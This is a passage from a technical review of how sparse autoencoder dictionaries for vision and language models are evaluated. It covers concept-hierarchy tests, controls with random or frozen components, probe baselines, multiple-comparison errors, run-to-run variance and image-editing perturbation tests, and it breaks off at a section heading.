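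Olson and colleagues trained SAEs on all 40 layers of DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels. Of 491,520 latents, 479 had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of the same number of random vectors and none of the encoder's own 61,440 outputs. Olson and colleagues don't say whether the 479 include latents for single classes. At layer 36, however, 90 latents that fired on several classes had perfect coverage. The categories these latents covered included whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays.

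These latents are good evidence that an SAE can find categories above the level of the labels. But the 479 latents are only about 0.1% of the dictionary, and the others could be anything from clean concepts with one stray class to noise. Many of the others come from early layers, where the vector that Olson and colleagues used contains almost no information about the image.

A Matryoshka SAE allows a different test, because its nested groups of latents suggest an order from general to specific. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik et al., 2025) compares this order with the taxonomy of iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things. For each latent, the paper finds the lowest common ancestor of the species to which the latent responds and measures that ancestor's depth in the taxonomy. Latents in later groups tend to have deeper,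 more specific ancestors, which supports the intended order, but only on average. Average depth would also rise if the early latents responded to birds and mammals and the later ones to oaks and beetles, even though no later latent would belong under an earlier one.

### Seven requirements for a learned hierarchy

WordNet and iNaturalist can only be used to test concepts they contain. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, instead build a hierarchy from the latents themselves. They set out seven requirements that a concept hierarchy should meet and measure each with a metric that needs no labels.

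| Requirement | Metric |
|---|---|
| Each latent is interpretable | Similarity of the images on which it fires |
| Children are more specific | Share of links where the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
| Siblings are related | Similarity between the typical images of a parent's children |
| A child implies its parent | Share of the child's firings on which the parent also fires |
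| The parent is at least as strong | Share of joint firings on which the parent's strength is not below the child's |
| A parent usually has a child | Share of the parent's firings on which at least one child fires |
| Strengths rise together | Rank correlation between the parent's strength and that of its strongest child |

The last metric uses only inputs on which at least one child fires. To see what it adds, suppose a dog latent and its only child, a terrier latent, fire on four images.

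| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog latent | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Terrier latent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The parent fires whenever the child does, so a yes-or-no test detects no problem. But the parent is at least as strong as the child on only two of the four images, and the rank correlation between their strengths is −1. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption, where the parent still fires but weakens as the child gets stronger.

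A small calculation shows how soft absorption can arise. Suppose an activation vector contains "dog" at strength 1 and "terrier" at strength t, with directions of length 1 at right angles. Suppose also that the terrier latent has learned a mixed direction, with half as much "dog" as "terrier". It supplies t/2 of the "dog" part, so the dog latent only has to add 1 − t/2. At t = 2 the dog latent is inactive, which is ordinary absorption. An L1 penalty favours the mixture, since at t = 1 the two latents' strengths add up to about 1.62, compared with 2 for separate directions. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, but with two latents available it reconstructs the vector exactly with either pair of directions, so its loss doesn't discourage the mixture.

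Grandien and colleagues trained six types of SAE on activation vectors from CLIP, DINOv2 and the multimodal language model Gemma 4 E2B. The SAEs had about 6,100 latents, with 64 active at a time. For five of the types, the researchers linked a parent latent to a child latent if the parent was active in at least 90% of the child's firings, with firings weighted by strength. They then removed very small groups and any latent with hundreds of children, because such latents are often noise that is almost always active. The sixth type, H-SAE, has a fixed hierarchy of 361 general latents, each with 16 specific ones.

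The table shows the hierarchies for CLIP, averaged over three training runs. Earlier sections describe the Matryoshka SAE with nested sizes. The version with nested sparsity has to reconstruct the input with several different numbers of active latents.

| SAE | Latents in the hierarchy | Latents at depth 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested sizes | 1,012 | 2 |
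| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,147 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0 | 0 |
| H-SAE (fixed) | 6,137 | 0 |

Even the ordinary TopK SAE did well on specificity and sibling similarity, but its strengths were inconsistent and its parents often fired without any of their children. Both Matryoshka types generally did better on the metrics for joint firing, but soft absorption remained. Only the version with nested sparsity produced a hierarchy with many latents below the second level. Matching Pursuit SAEs produced no hierarchy, probably because choosing latents one at a time keeps related ones from firing together.

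H-SAE shows that building a hierarchy into a dictionary doesn't guarantee that its features form a hierarchy of concepts. Its parent and child features are designed to fire together, but in most links the child was no more specific than its parent, and many children had no clear interpretation.

Some of the links found in the other SAEs show how the network organises concepts. In CLIP, a latent for "pool" had swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables below it, presumably because CLIP learned from captions that use the same word for all of them. A test against WordNet would count this as an error by the dictionary, though the SAE may have captured CLIP's own grouping correctly.

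The metrics have weaknesses. The 90% rule links two latents only if the parent is active nearly every time the child is. If absorption stopped a dog latent from activating on most terriers, the rule would not link it to the terrier latent, so the resulting hierarchy understates ordinary absorption. The specificity metric counts a link as correct even if the child's score is only slightly higher than the parent's. It relies on a similarity score that Pach and colleagues tested by asking people which of two sets of images was more focused on one thing. People agreed with the score 79% of the time overall, but only 56% of the time when the two sets' scores differed by less than 0.1.

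The requirement that the parent be at least as strong as the child also assumes that strength measures evidence. If a network represented "terrier" with a longer vector than "dog", a perfect dictionary would fail the requirement. Grandien and colleagues expect it to hold only on average, because there can be exceptions in single images. For instance, a network can have stronger evidence that an image shows an egg than that the egg is a chicken's.

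### Human concepts in an SAE's own lattice

Zhang and colleagues combine the two approaches by placing human concepts in the structure that an SAE's latents already form. One latent lies below another if it fires only on tokens where the other also fires. Adding the sets of tokens on which several latents fire at once turns this ordering into a concept lattice, where a concept can have several parents, unlike in a tree.

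They tested the same 36 SAEs on 1,628 concepts. Most concern spelling, including 26 first letters, 319 two-letter prefixes and 1,101 three-letter prefixes. Another 16 are handwritten word lists, such as weekdays and months. For each concept, they took the latents that fire on at least 70% of its tokens and chose the one that fires on the fewest tokens overall. Requiring a latent to fire on every token of the concept would have left most of the broader concepts without one.

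The round trip then goes from the latent back to the smallest human concept that contains at least 70% of the tokens the latent fires on, ignoring concepts that cover more than half of all tokens. Suppose 1,000 tokens start with "s", and the chosen latent fires on 800 of them and on 200 other tokens. Then 80% of the latent's tokens start with "s", so the trip ends at the concept where it began, "starts with s", unless a smaller concept also contains at least 70% of the latent's tokens. If the latent fired on 800 other tokens instead of 200, only half of its tokens would start with "s", and the trip might end at a broader concept, such as "s is one of the first two letters".

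A concept can return to itself only if a single latent has both recall and precision of at least 0.7 for it, so the round trip is a strict test of one-to-one matching. It doesn't measure whether the dictionary has kept the information, because a concept spread cleanly over three latents would fail the test.

On average across the SAEs, only 0.3% of the concepts returned to themselves, 37.5% returned as a broader concept, and none returned as a narrower one. The 0.3% is so low mostly because two-thirds of the concepts are three-letter prefixes such as "str", and a separate direction for each would be of little use to a language model. First letters returned to themselves in 6% of cases. In the TopK SAE with about 4,000 latents, about half of the first letters did so at L0 values from 20 to 40, so the result also depends heavily on sparsity.

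The results for links between concepts were not much better. The table shows the results for pairs in which one concept is part of another. Each control replaces the narrower concept with an equally large random part of the broader one.

| Pair | Latents stay nested | Both get the same latent | Latents not nested | No latent for the broader concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-letter prefix in first letter | 0.3% | 38.2% | 26.8% | 34.3% |
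| Control | 0.1% | 64.1% | 1.4% | 34.3% |
| Word list in its group | 12.4% | 20.7% | 59.8% | 6.6% |
| Control | 0.8% | 79.0% | 13.4% | 6.6% |

The controls show that the matching rule alone doesn't explain the failures to nest. The prefix pairs fail because the letter latents don't detect only first letters. The latent for "b" also fires on "getBean" and "listBox", so its concept is closer to "b near the start" than to "starts with b". As a result, the prefix "tw" in one SAE fits the latents for both "t" and "w", and the rule assigns it to the one for "w" because that latent fires on fewer tokens. Semantic groups also break up. Weekdays often have their own latent, but it usually isn't nested within the latent for time words.

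Starting from the SAE gives a more favourable result, as long as the upper latent is specific. Zhang and colleagues took pairs in which one latent (the upper one) fires on at least 70% of the other's tokens, and had a language model write rules for both and test them on new tokens. When the upper latent fired on fewer than 1% of all tokens, 70% of 40 pairs were true "is a kind of" links, such as Reuters and CNN under news media. When it fired on more than 10%, only 3% were. Successful pairs are a minority because most latents have an upper latent too broad to be useful.

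The two directions aren't equally difficult, because a language model can write a rule for almost any set of tokens, while a human concept can only be matched to latents that already exist. The study also covers only isolated tokens, so it can't reveal concepts that depend on longer text. Still, it gives a reason not to treat every failed link as missing knowledge, since the SAE may have grouped the same tokens differently.

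### Building the taxonomy into the dictionary

Researchers can train SAEs to follow a human hierarchy if they don't do so by themselves. *TaxoSAE* uses a stack of three SAEs, one for each level of a taxonomy. The lowest takes the language model's activation vector as input and has one reserved latent for each of the most specific concepts, such as "cow". The next takes the reconstruction from the one below as input and has latents for broader concepts, such as "mammal". The top SAE has latents for "vertebrate" and "invertebrate". Each SAE also has 10,000 latents without an assigned concept.

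The training questions have labels only for the most specific concept, and the broader concepts come from the taxonomy. Suppose the lowest SAE assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "cow", 0.2 to "antelope" and 0.3 to "eagle". These add up to 0.7 for "mammal" and 0.3 for "bird", so the loss trains the next SAE to activate "mammal". The training objective therefore includes the rule that a cow is a mammal.

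Guo and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. The most specific concepts were 18 animals and 18 biographical relations, such as "birth city". For comparison, they trained the same stack without labels and then used labels to choose a latent for each concept. The table shows how often the most active of the assigned latents was the right one.

| Question and concept to read | TaxoSAE | Latents chosen afterwards |
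|---|---|---|
| About an animal, its class | 86.9% | 53.1% |
| About a class of animals, that class | 47.9% | 22.5% |
| About a relation, its broader type | 100.0% | 82.1% |
| About a broader type of relation, that type | 69.8% | 61.4% |

TaxoSAE was trained only on questions about specific animals and relations, so the second and fourth rows test it on new kinds of questions. Its advantage didn't extend to every level of the hierarchy. For questions about vertebrates or invertebrates in general, it activated the correct one of the two latents 50.6% of the time, about the same as guessing.

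Good results in the first and third rows are little evidence that GPT-2 organises animals or relations in this way, because Guo and colleagues trained the SAEs to give these answers and had also fine-tuned GPT-2 on the "is a kind of" links. When they removed the loss that ties latents to the taxonomy, accuracy for the relations fell to about the level of randomly assigned latents. Agreement with an ontology used in training therefore shows that the training worked and that the activation vectors contain enough information to tell the concepts apart, but not that the dictionary discovered those concepts or the links between them.

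Concepts left out of the training provide better evidence. Guo and colleagues asked about 24 such animals, four from each class, including pigs, parrots and beetles. TaxoSAE activated the right class for 63.9% of the questions, compared with 26.0% for latents chosen afterwards and 16.7% for guessing. The SAEs were not trained on the fact that a beetle is an insect, so this information must have come from GPT-2. Accuracy varied by animal. It was at least 99% for 12 of them, and most of the errors were on a few others, including sparrows, cod and ants.

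Success with new animals doesn't show that the stack caused it. Guo and colleagues also trained a single SAE with labels for all three levels of the biographical relations, and it identified the concepts about as well as TaxoSAE. The stack made a difference when they edited the latents. Replacing one relation with another produced the matching answer in 84.7% of cases with TaxoSAE and in 5.5% with the single SAE, where the latents for the broader concepts didn't change.

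Another useful control would be to train on a false taxonomy that groups cows with insects and eagles with molluscs. If this worked just as well for the 18 known animals, their scores would reflect only how well SAEs can learn an arbitrary grouping. The new animals would then show whether the real taxonomy has any advantage, since nothing in GPT-2 should place a new mammal with the insects.

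## Baselines and statistical errors

Most evaluations of dictionaries need at least one control, because a search through thousands of latents nearly always finds some that fit a concept, even if the dictionary is worthless. A control repeats a test without the thing that should explain the result, for example by training on a false taxonomy.

### How chance produces a match

Suppose a researcher tests a dictionary on 20 texts, ten with a concept and ten without. The dictionary has 4,096 latents, and each fires on any text with probability ½, whatever the text is about. Each latent has a 0.59% chance of classifying at least 16 texts correctly, so about 24 can be expected to do this. The best one will usually get 17 or 18 right. If the researcher reports only that latent, the dictionary seems to have a detector with an accuracy of 85% or 90%.

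A latent chosen because it matched the concept by chance on 20 texts would be right about half the time on 1,000 new ones. Testing on new texts corrects the chosen latent's score, but a better latent may already have been passed over. A latent with a true accuracy of 80% has only a 21% chance of getting 18 or more of the 20 texts right, so a latent that scored higher by chance can easily be chosen instead. Held-out data also don't help if, for example, texts with the concept are always longer in both samples, because a latent that responds to length can then score well on both.

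Another remedy is to correct for multiple comparisons. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual 5% significance level by the number of latents. With 4,096 latents the level becomes 0.0012%, and on 20 texts only a perfect score reaches it. A latent with a true accuracy of 90% would pass 12% of the time. On 100 texts, 72 correct answers are enough, and the same latent would almost certainly pass. If the researcher also tests 1,000 concepts, there are about 4 million latent-concept pairs, and a perfect score on 20 texts is no longer significant.

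The Bonferroni correction is too strict when many latents fire on the same texts. A researcher can instead shuffle the labels many times, record the best score of any latent each time, and check whether the best score on the real labels is higher than 95% of these. With either method, a significant score can still be poor. On 10,000 texts, for example, an accuracy of about 52% is enough for a latent to pass the Bonferroni correction.

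The third remedy is to run the same search on an untrained control and subtract its score. Each latent in an untrained dictionary responds to an arbitrary direction in activation space, and some of these directions point roughly towards the concept. Such latents also do well on new texts, and the other two remedies don't correct for them. In 2,304 dimensions, the best of 73,728 random directions would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.09 with a given concept's direction. But if nearly all the variation in the data lay in 20 dimensions, the best similarity within those dimensions would be about 0.8.

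The difference between the trained latent's score and the control's score is affected by noise in both. It can only be small when the control scores well, as it did for "player has a queen" in chess. A clear difference shows only that training helped. The trained latent could still be detecting a keyword instead of the concept, and wrong labels could be lowering both scores.

### What each comparison can show

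Researchers use several controls and baselines, and each one answers a different question.

| Comparison | Question | What a tie suggests |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on a network with random weights | Did the network's training contribute to the score? | The score comes from the inputs or the network's design |
| Random dictionary | Did training the dictionary contribute? | Any dictionary of this size would do |
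| Frozen decoder | Did learning the directions contribute? | A trained encoder can manage with random directions |
| Raw neurons | Is the dictionary better than the network's own units? | The dictionary has not made the concept easier to find |
| PCA | Is it better than an ordinary change of axes? | Sparsity and extra latents have not helped |
| Linear probe | How well can a labelled direction detect the concept? | The latent is as good as a supervised detector |

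A tie counts against the dictionary in every row except the last. Benson and colleagues' Earth study shows why one comparison isn't enough, because its trained SAE was far better than the frozen-decoder SAE at reconstruction but not clearly better at matching map classes.

The comparisons also have to give each method the same number of units to choose from. A network with activation vectors of 2,304 numbers has only 2,304 raw entries or PCA components, while its SAE may have 73,728 latents. In the 20-text example, the best of 2,304 random units would typically get 17 texts right, and the best of 73,728 would get 19. An SAE can beat the raw entries just by having more latents. Comparing it with a random dictionary of the same width and L0 avoids this problem.

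### SAEs with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues tested how much SAE scores depend on learning by fixing parts of the SAE at random values. They used three versions.

- In the frozen decoder, the directions stay random, as in the Earth study.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, training can move each direction, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine when each latent fires stay random. Training can change only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

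They trained these versions and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens, using two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma, with an L0 of 160, averaged over three random starts. Probing accuracy comes from SAEBench's sparse probing test, where guessing would score about 0.50. Causal editing measures whether editing latents changes one fact in the model's output without changing others.

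| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

For single latents, the frozen encoder scored 0.138 above guessing and the trained SAE scored 0.221 above. About 60% of the trained SAE's apparent success therefore doesn't require learning when latents should fire. Scores for latent descriptions were also close, at 0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder and 0.90 for the trained SAE.

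Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that their baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. No single baseline matches them on every measure. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing, and the soft-frozen decoder comes closest on reconstruction and editing. Choosing the best baseline separately for each measure is a form of selection. Across all layers, models and versions, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for single-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing. If there were no real differences, one or two of each 30 would be significant by chance. The remaining comparisons aren't good evidence of equality, because three runs are too few to detect a small difference.

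The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6, with any direction at right angles to that starting point, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random start is extremely unlikely to have a similarity of at least 0.8 with a given concept's direction, but a direction can carry a lot of information about a concept at lower similarities. They also tried a limit of 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31 with a direction at right angles to the start. With that limit, the probing score fell from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681.

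The frozen decoder is a cleaner control for directions, but its encoder is still trained, so training can adjust when its latents activate. Its good probing score therefore shows that probing is poor evidence about the decoder's directions, not that trained latents detect concepts by luck. Steering a model depends on those directions, and the frozen decoder does clearly worse on causal editing.

One objection is that testing latents one at a time underrates a trained SAE, because latents may represent concepts in groups. Korznikov and colleagues reply that with five latents, the best baseline for each SAE was still only 3–8% behind it, and that most uses of SAEs depend on single latents having a meaning. They present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs.

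### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

Randomizing the network's weights tests whether the score reflects anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three versions that had random weights. Two had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, and one of these kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. The third had Pythia's weights from before training.

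They also needed a case in which the method should fail, so they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, even when the token was a repeat.

For each SAE, a language model described 100 randomly chosen latents. It then read texts with some tokens highlighted and used the description to judge whether the latent fired on those tokens. In the largest Pythia model, the AUROC of these judgements was similar for the trained and random networks at every layer tested, and close to chance for the version with meaningless inputs. Heap and colleagues also trained SAEs on ten times as much text for two models and got similar results.

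Random networks can produce these scores because they preserve structure in their input. If an input vector is a sparse sum z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + …, which has the same sparse coefficients but new directions. Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random networks with nonlinear layers may even make their inputs look sparser. They did not determine which effect matters more in transformers.

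An SAE trained on a random network can find a latent that fires on one word, such as "trainers", and a description of that latent will score well. To separate such latents from more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of each latent's activity across tokens. A latent that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one whose activity is spread equally over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. Some latents in the trained models responded to many tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

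The SAEs on trained models had therefore found something that the average description score missed, and Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim otherwise. Trained and random models also don't always score similarly. Random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored lower than the trained ones, and Bricken and colleagues found a clear gap between the trained and random versions of their one-layer transformer. Random networks also did much worse in the chess tests. Heap and colleagues suggest that board games differ from language, where concepts are rare and often tied to particular words.

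In a test with known concepts, a random network is a demanding control only if it receives the real tokens. It will do well on "contains the word coffee" and should do badly on a concept that no single word indicates. If it also does well on the second kind of concept, the texts probably contain a clue that their writers did not notice.

### SAE probes and stronger baselines

A dictionary can also look good because it is compared with a weak baseline. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. For most experiments they used the last token's activation vector at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The baselines were five standard classifiers, including logistic regression. The SAE probes were logistic regressions on 16 or 128 latents, selected as in SAEBench's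 sparse probing test.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared two toolkits, one with only the baselines and one that also included SAE probes. For each task, they used validation data to select one method from each toolkit and separate test data to score it. Picking the best SAE probe by its test score would have favoured SAEs by giving them many attempts. They selected an SAE probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test score was slightly lower with the larger toolkit than with the baselines alone.

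Adding SAE probes brought no average improvement with few training examples or unbalanced classes, although their latents already resemble concepts, which might be expected to help when training data are poor. In direct comparisons, logistic regression did better than SAE probes when some labels were wrong or the test inputs differed from the training inputs. In one task, a latent for "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase.

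Some apparent advantages disappeared when the baselines improved. Bricken and colleagues had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones when both used the maximum over all tokens in a text. For a latent, this maximum records whether it fired anywhere. For raw activation vectors, it combines entries from different tokens into a vector that may mean nothing, so the baseline suffers. Kantamneni and colleagues built a better one that learns which tokens matter:

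score = a₁(x₁ · v) + a₂(x₂ · v) + … + aₙ(xₙ · v)

Here xₜ is the activation vector of token t and v is a learned direction. The weights aₜ add up to 1 and are larger for tokens whose vectors point along a second learned direction.

| SAE probe | Baselines | Share of tasks the SAE won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two on validation data | Better of last token and learned weights | 8.7% |

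Much of the large benefit that SAEs appear to get from the whole text, based on the first two rows, came from the extra tokens. The last row shows that ordinary probes can use these tokens too.

Logistic regression also picked up the dataset faults that SAE latents revealed. One latent had an AUROC of 0.82 for telling AI text from human text, but it fired mainly on punctuation, because the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the logistic regression also responded most strongly to punctuation. Another latent helped to reveal wrong labels in a grammar dataset, and logistic regression flagged similar sentences. On the mislabelled sentences, however, the single latent agreed with the corrected labels much more often than the regression did, possibly because one latent is too simple to learn the labellers' mistakes.

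These results show how useful a dictionary is, so they are only indirect evidence about whether it contains the right concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a dictionary of a network's true concepts might barely improve on a linear probe. A latent can also match a concept very well in a task where the SAE probe does worse than the baseline.

Gallifant and colleagues (2025) did find an advantage for SAE-based classifiers, but their baseline used only the last token. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* argues that the two studies need not contradict each other, because they also differ in how they select latents and train classifiers. To settle the question, researchers would need to keep the model, layer, data and tuning effort the same and change one choice at a time.

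### Different latents from different runs

Even a fair comparison can depend on randomness in training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activation vectors in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They paired the latents one to one by the similarity of their encoder directions, then again by their decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

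By this rule, two TopK SAEs with about 32,000 latents for a small Pythia model shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even among nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of an average SAE's latents had no match in any of the others. The overlap was smaller in wider dictionaries and those with more active latents, and larger after longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty shared a larger fraction of their latents than TopK SAEs did.

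The unshared latents had less accurate descriptions on average, but many scored well, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single run therefore probably misses many interpretable latents that another run would find. This matters most for claims about particular concepts. Suppose two runs each cover 600 of 1,000 concepts but have only 400 of these in common. Both runs have 60% coverage, but 400 concepts are covered by only one of them.

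Agreement between SAEs can also be misleading if they started from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope used the same random seed. Some of the similarity that other researchers found between latents at neighbouring layers may therefore come from the shared seed.

Benchmark scores vary between runs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report substantial noise in SAEBench, which makes small improvements hard to detect. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation of single-latent probing scores for fully trained SAEs was around 0.03. With that much variation, two equally good designs trained once each would differ by more than 0.04 about a third of the time. Detecting a true difference of 0.02 with 80% probability would require about 36 runs of each design. Korznikov and colleagues needed 12 hours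 per SAE on one A100 chip, so these 72 runs would take over 800 hours.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 and found a slight but not statistically significant improvement in the newer ones. Random variation is less of a problem in synthetic tests. On SynthSAEBench, the spread across five random seeds was too small to see in the graphs for most designs.

### Rare concepts

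Chance matches are a bigger problem for rare concepts. Suppose a concept occurs in 5 of 1,000 texts, and each of 4,096 latents fires on 10 texts chosen at random. Three or four latents will probably fire on two of the five positive texts by chance, which gives them an F1 of 4/15, or 0.27. With 100,000 texts and the same frequencies, the best random latent would fire on about 15 of the 500 positive texts, and its F1 would be only 0.02. In a small dataset, the average F1 over many rare concepts can therefore seem good even when none of them has a real match. Reporting the number of positive texts and the best score under shuffled labels would reveal this.

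A test in which all concepts are equally common can also hide a dictionary's tendency to leave out rare ones. In Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data with widely varying frequencies, the SAEs recovered almost only the most frequent directions. TopK did best, recovering 43% of the directions, compared with 99.9% when all directions were equally common.

### Chosen examples and strongest activations

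Papers often illustrate a dictionary with a few striking latents. Korznikov and colleagues also found striking latents in their frozen SAEs, including one for expressions about future events and deadlines. About 30% of sampled latents in a frozen-encoder SAE had description scores above 0.7. If that rate held across all 73,728 latents in the dictionary, an author could choose from about 22,000 examples. A random sample of latents gives a fairer impression, especially when shown beside a random sample from a control.

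A latent can also look more precise than it is when people see only the inputs on which it fires most strongly. Suppose a latent fires on 10,000 inputs, and that the top 100 are all about Italy but only 30% of the rest are. Anyone who reads the top 15 will conclude it is a latent for Italy, but its precision is only 0.31. Bricken and colleagues' latent for Arabic script showed a milder form of this pattern.

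The usual method of describing latents is prone to this error. In Korznikov and colleagues' version, a language model is given up to 15 of the strongest examples and writes a description from them. The test of that description also includes weaker activations, so a description that fits only the strongest ones should score somewhat lower. Heap and colleagues' entropy measure uses only the strongest examples, so it might not detect that a latent that fires strongly on one word also fires weakly on hundreds of others.

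A misleading description can also hide a good match. A language model had described one latent as "names of researchers and scientific authors", but Kantamneni and colleagues found that it had an AUROC of 0.989 for places in Italy. Scoring latents against labelled concepts avoids both mistakes if the score includes inputs on which the latent fires weakly or not at all.

### Tuning on the test ontology

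Researchers choose the SAE's width and L0, the firing threshold, the number of latents per concept and other settings before they publish a score. If they use the test score to make these choices, the published score will be too high, even if they selected every latent on separate texts. Suppose 20 versions of an SAE all have a true score of 0.70, and their measured scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest measured score will be about 0.76 on average.

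Testing on new texts for the same concepts only partly solves this, because a setting can suit those particular concepts. A threshold tuned on dog breeds may not work for emotions. Researchers can tune on some branches of the ontology and report the score on others, as Jørgensen and Hansen did with their forums. They should tune the baselines on the same branches and with the same effort. Otherwise, the SAE gains an advantage unrelated to its latents.

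### A checklist

| Error | Check |
|---|---|
| Lucky match | Select latents and thresholds on one set of texts and score them on another |
| Too many comparisons | Correct for every latent and concept tested, and report the size of the score |
| Credit for dictionary size | Run the same search on a random dictionary with equal width and L0 |
| Credit for the input | Train an SAE on a random network that receives the real tokens |
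| Credit for unlearned directions | Compare with a frozen decoder, using the same version for every measure |
| Weak baseline | Give linear probes the same tokens and tuning as the SAE |
| Lucky training run | Train several SAEs from different random starts and report the spread |
| Inflated scores for rare concepts | Report the number of positive texts and the best score under shuffled labels |
| Chosen examples | Show a random sample of latents |
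| Top-activation bias | Include weak firings and inputs on which the latent is silent |
| Tuning on the test ontology | Keep some branches of the ontology for the final test |

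## Testing whether a matched latent tracks and controls its concept

A latent can match a concept's labels because it responds to something that usually accompanies the concept. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) give the example of a latent matched to "sports ball". The four photographs that activated it most strongly all related to tennis, but one showed no ball. The latent may represent tennis, and testing on new photographs wouldn't reveal this if balls and tennis also appeared together in them.

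Researchers can separate a concept from whatever usually occurs with it by changing one thing and keeping the rest fixed. To test whether a latent tracks the concept, they change the concept in the input and see whether the latent's activation changes. To test whether the latent controls the concept, they change the latent and see whether the network's behaviour changes. A latent can pass one test and fail the other. For example, a latent could activate on every mention of coffee even though later layers didn't use it. Another could make a model write about coffee when researchers forced it on, but normally activate only on the word "espresso".

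### Editing one attribute of an image

Klotz and colleagues changed the input by editing labelled photographs with the image generator Flux2, making pairs that differ in one attribute. The photographs came from two collections, CUB (birds) and COCO (everyday scenes). For birds, they changed an attribute, such as the breast pattern from solid to spotted, and gave the generator a second photograph showing the new pattern. For scenes, they only removed objects, because an added object could look unnatural, such as a car in a living room. They made 2,933 bird pairs covering 43 attributes and 2,534 scene pairs covering 79 kinds of object.

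The researchers trained BatchTopK, Matryoshka, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on activation vectors from CLIP and DINOv2, with one vector per image. The dictionaries had 128, 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 latents. All types except JumpReLU had 32 active latents per image. Using the original photographs, they matched concepts to either the best single latent or a group of up to three chosen by their matching algorithm. They then tested these matches on the edited pairs.

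Their perturbation score, called TAPAScore, counts a group as active if at least one of its latents fires. For each edit, it compares the groups matched to the added and the removed attribute before and after:

Score = (change in the share of images on which the "added" group fires) − (change in the share on which the "removed" group fires)

Suppose 100 edits change a solid breast to a striped one.

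| Latents matched to | Fire before the edit | Fire after the edit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped breast (added) | 10 | 70 | +0.60 |
| Solid breast (removed) | 80 | 30 | −0.50 |

The score is 0.60 − (−0.50), or 1.10. The maximum is 2 for the birds but 1 for the scenes, where nothing is added, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. A latent that always fires scores 0. So does a latent that responds to the species or the background, if the edit doesn't change them.

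The score can be too strict because it ignores how strongly a latent fires. If removing a ball cuts a latent's activation from 5 to 0.1, the latent still counts as firing. The score can also be too lenient with latents that are broader than their concept. In one SAE, latents matched to "orange upperparts" also fired on birds with orange underparts. An edit that turns a bird's upperparts orange should switch these latents on, and the score would count that as a success.

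A separate measure could detect this second problem. Klotz and colleagues counted how often groups switched on or off when an edit was not supposed to change their matched attributes. This happened in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. The researchers call these rates low, but 21% is substantial. They also don't report the rate for edited attributes in the same form, which would show how much more often a group responds to its own concept than to others.

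Generator errors may account for some of these switches. The researchers had a classifier flag doubtful bird pairs and reviewed only those by hand. In a later blind check of 150 unflagged bird pairs, they rejected 10.7%. If a tenth of the bird edits had changed nothing, a perfect set of latents would score 1.8 instead of 2. Scenes were harder to edit, and reviewers rejected 36% of those that passed the classifier, mostly because part of the object was still there. People checked every scene pair in the final set, so it probably has fewer remaining errors.

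### Which metrics notice that an SAE is untrained?

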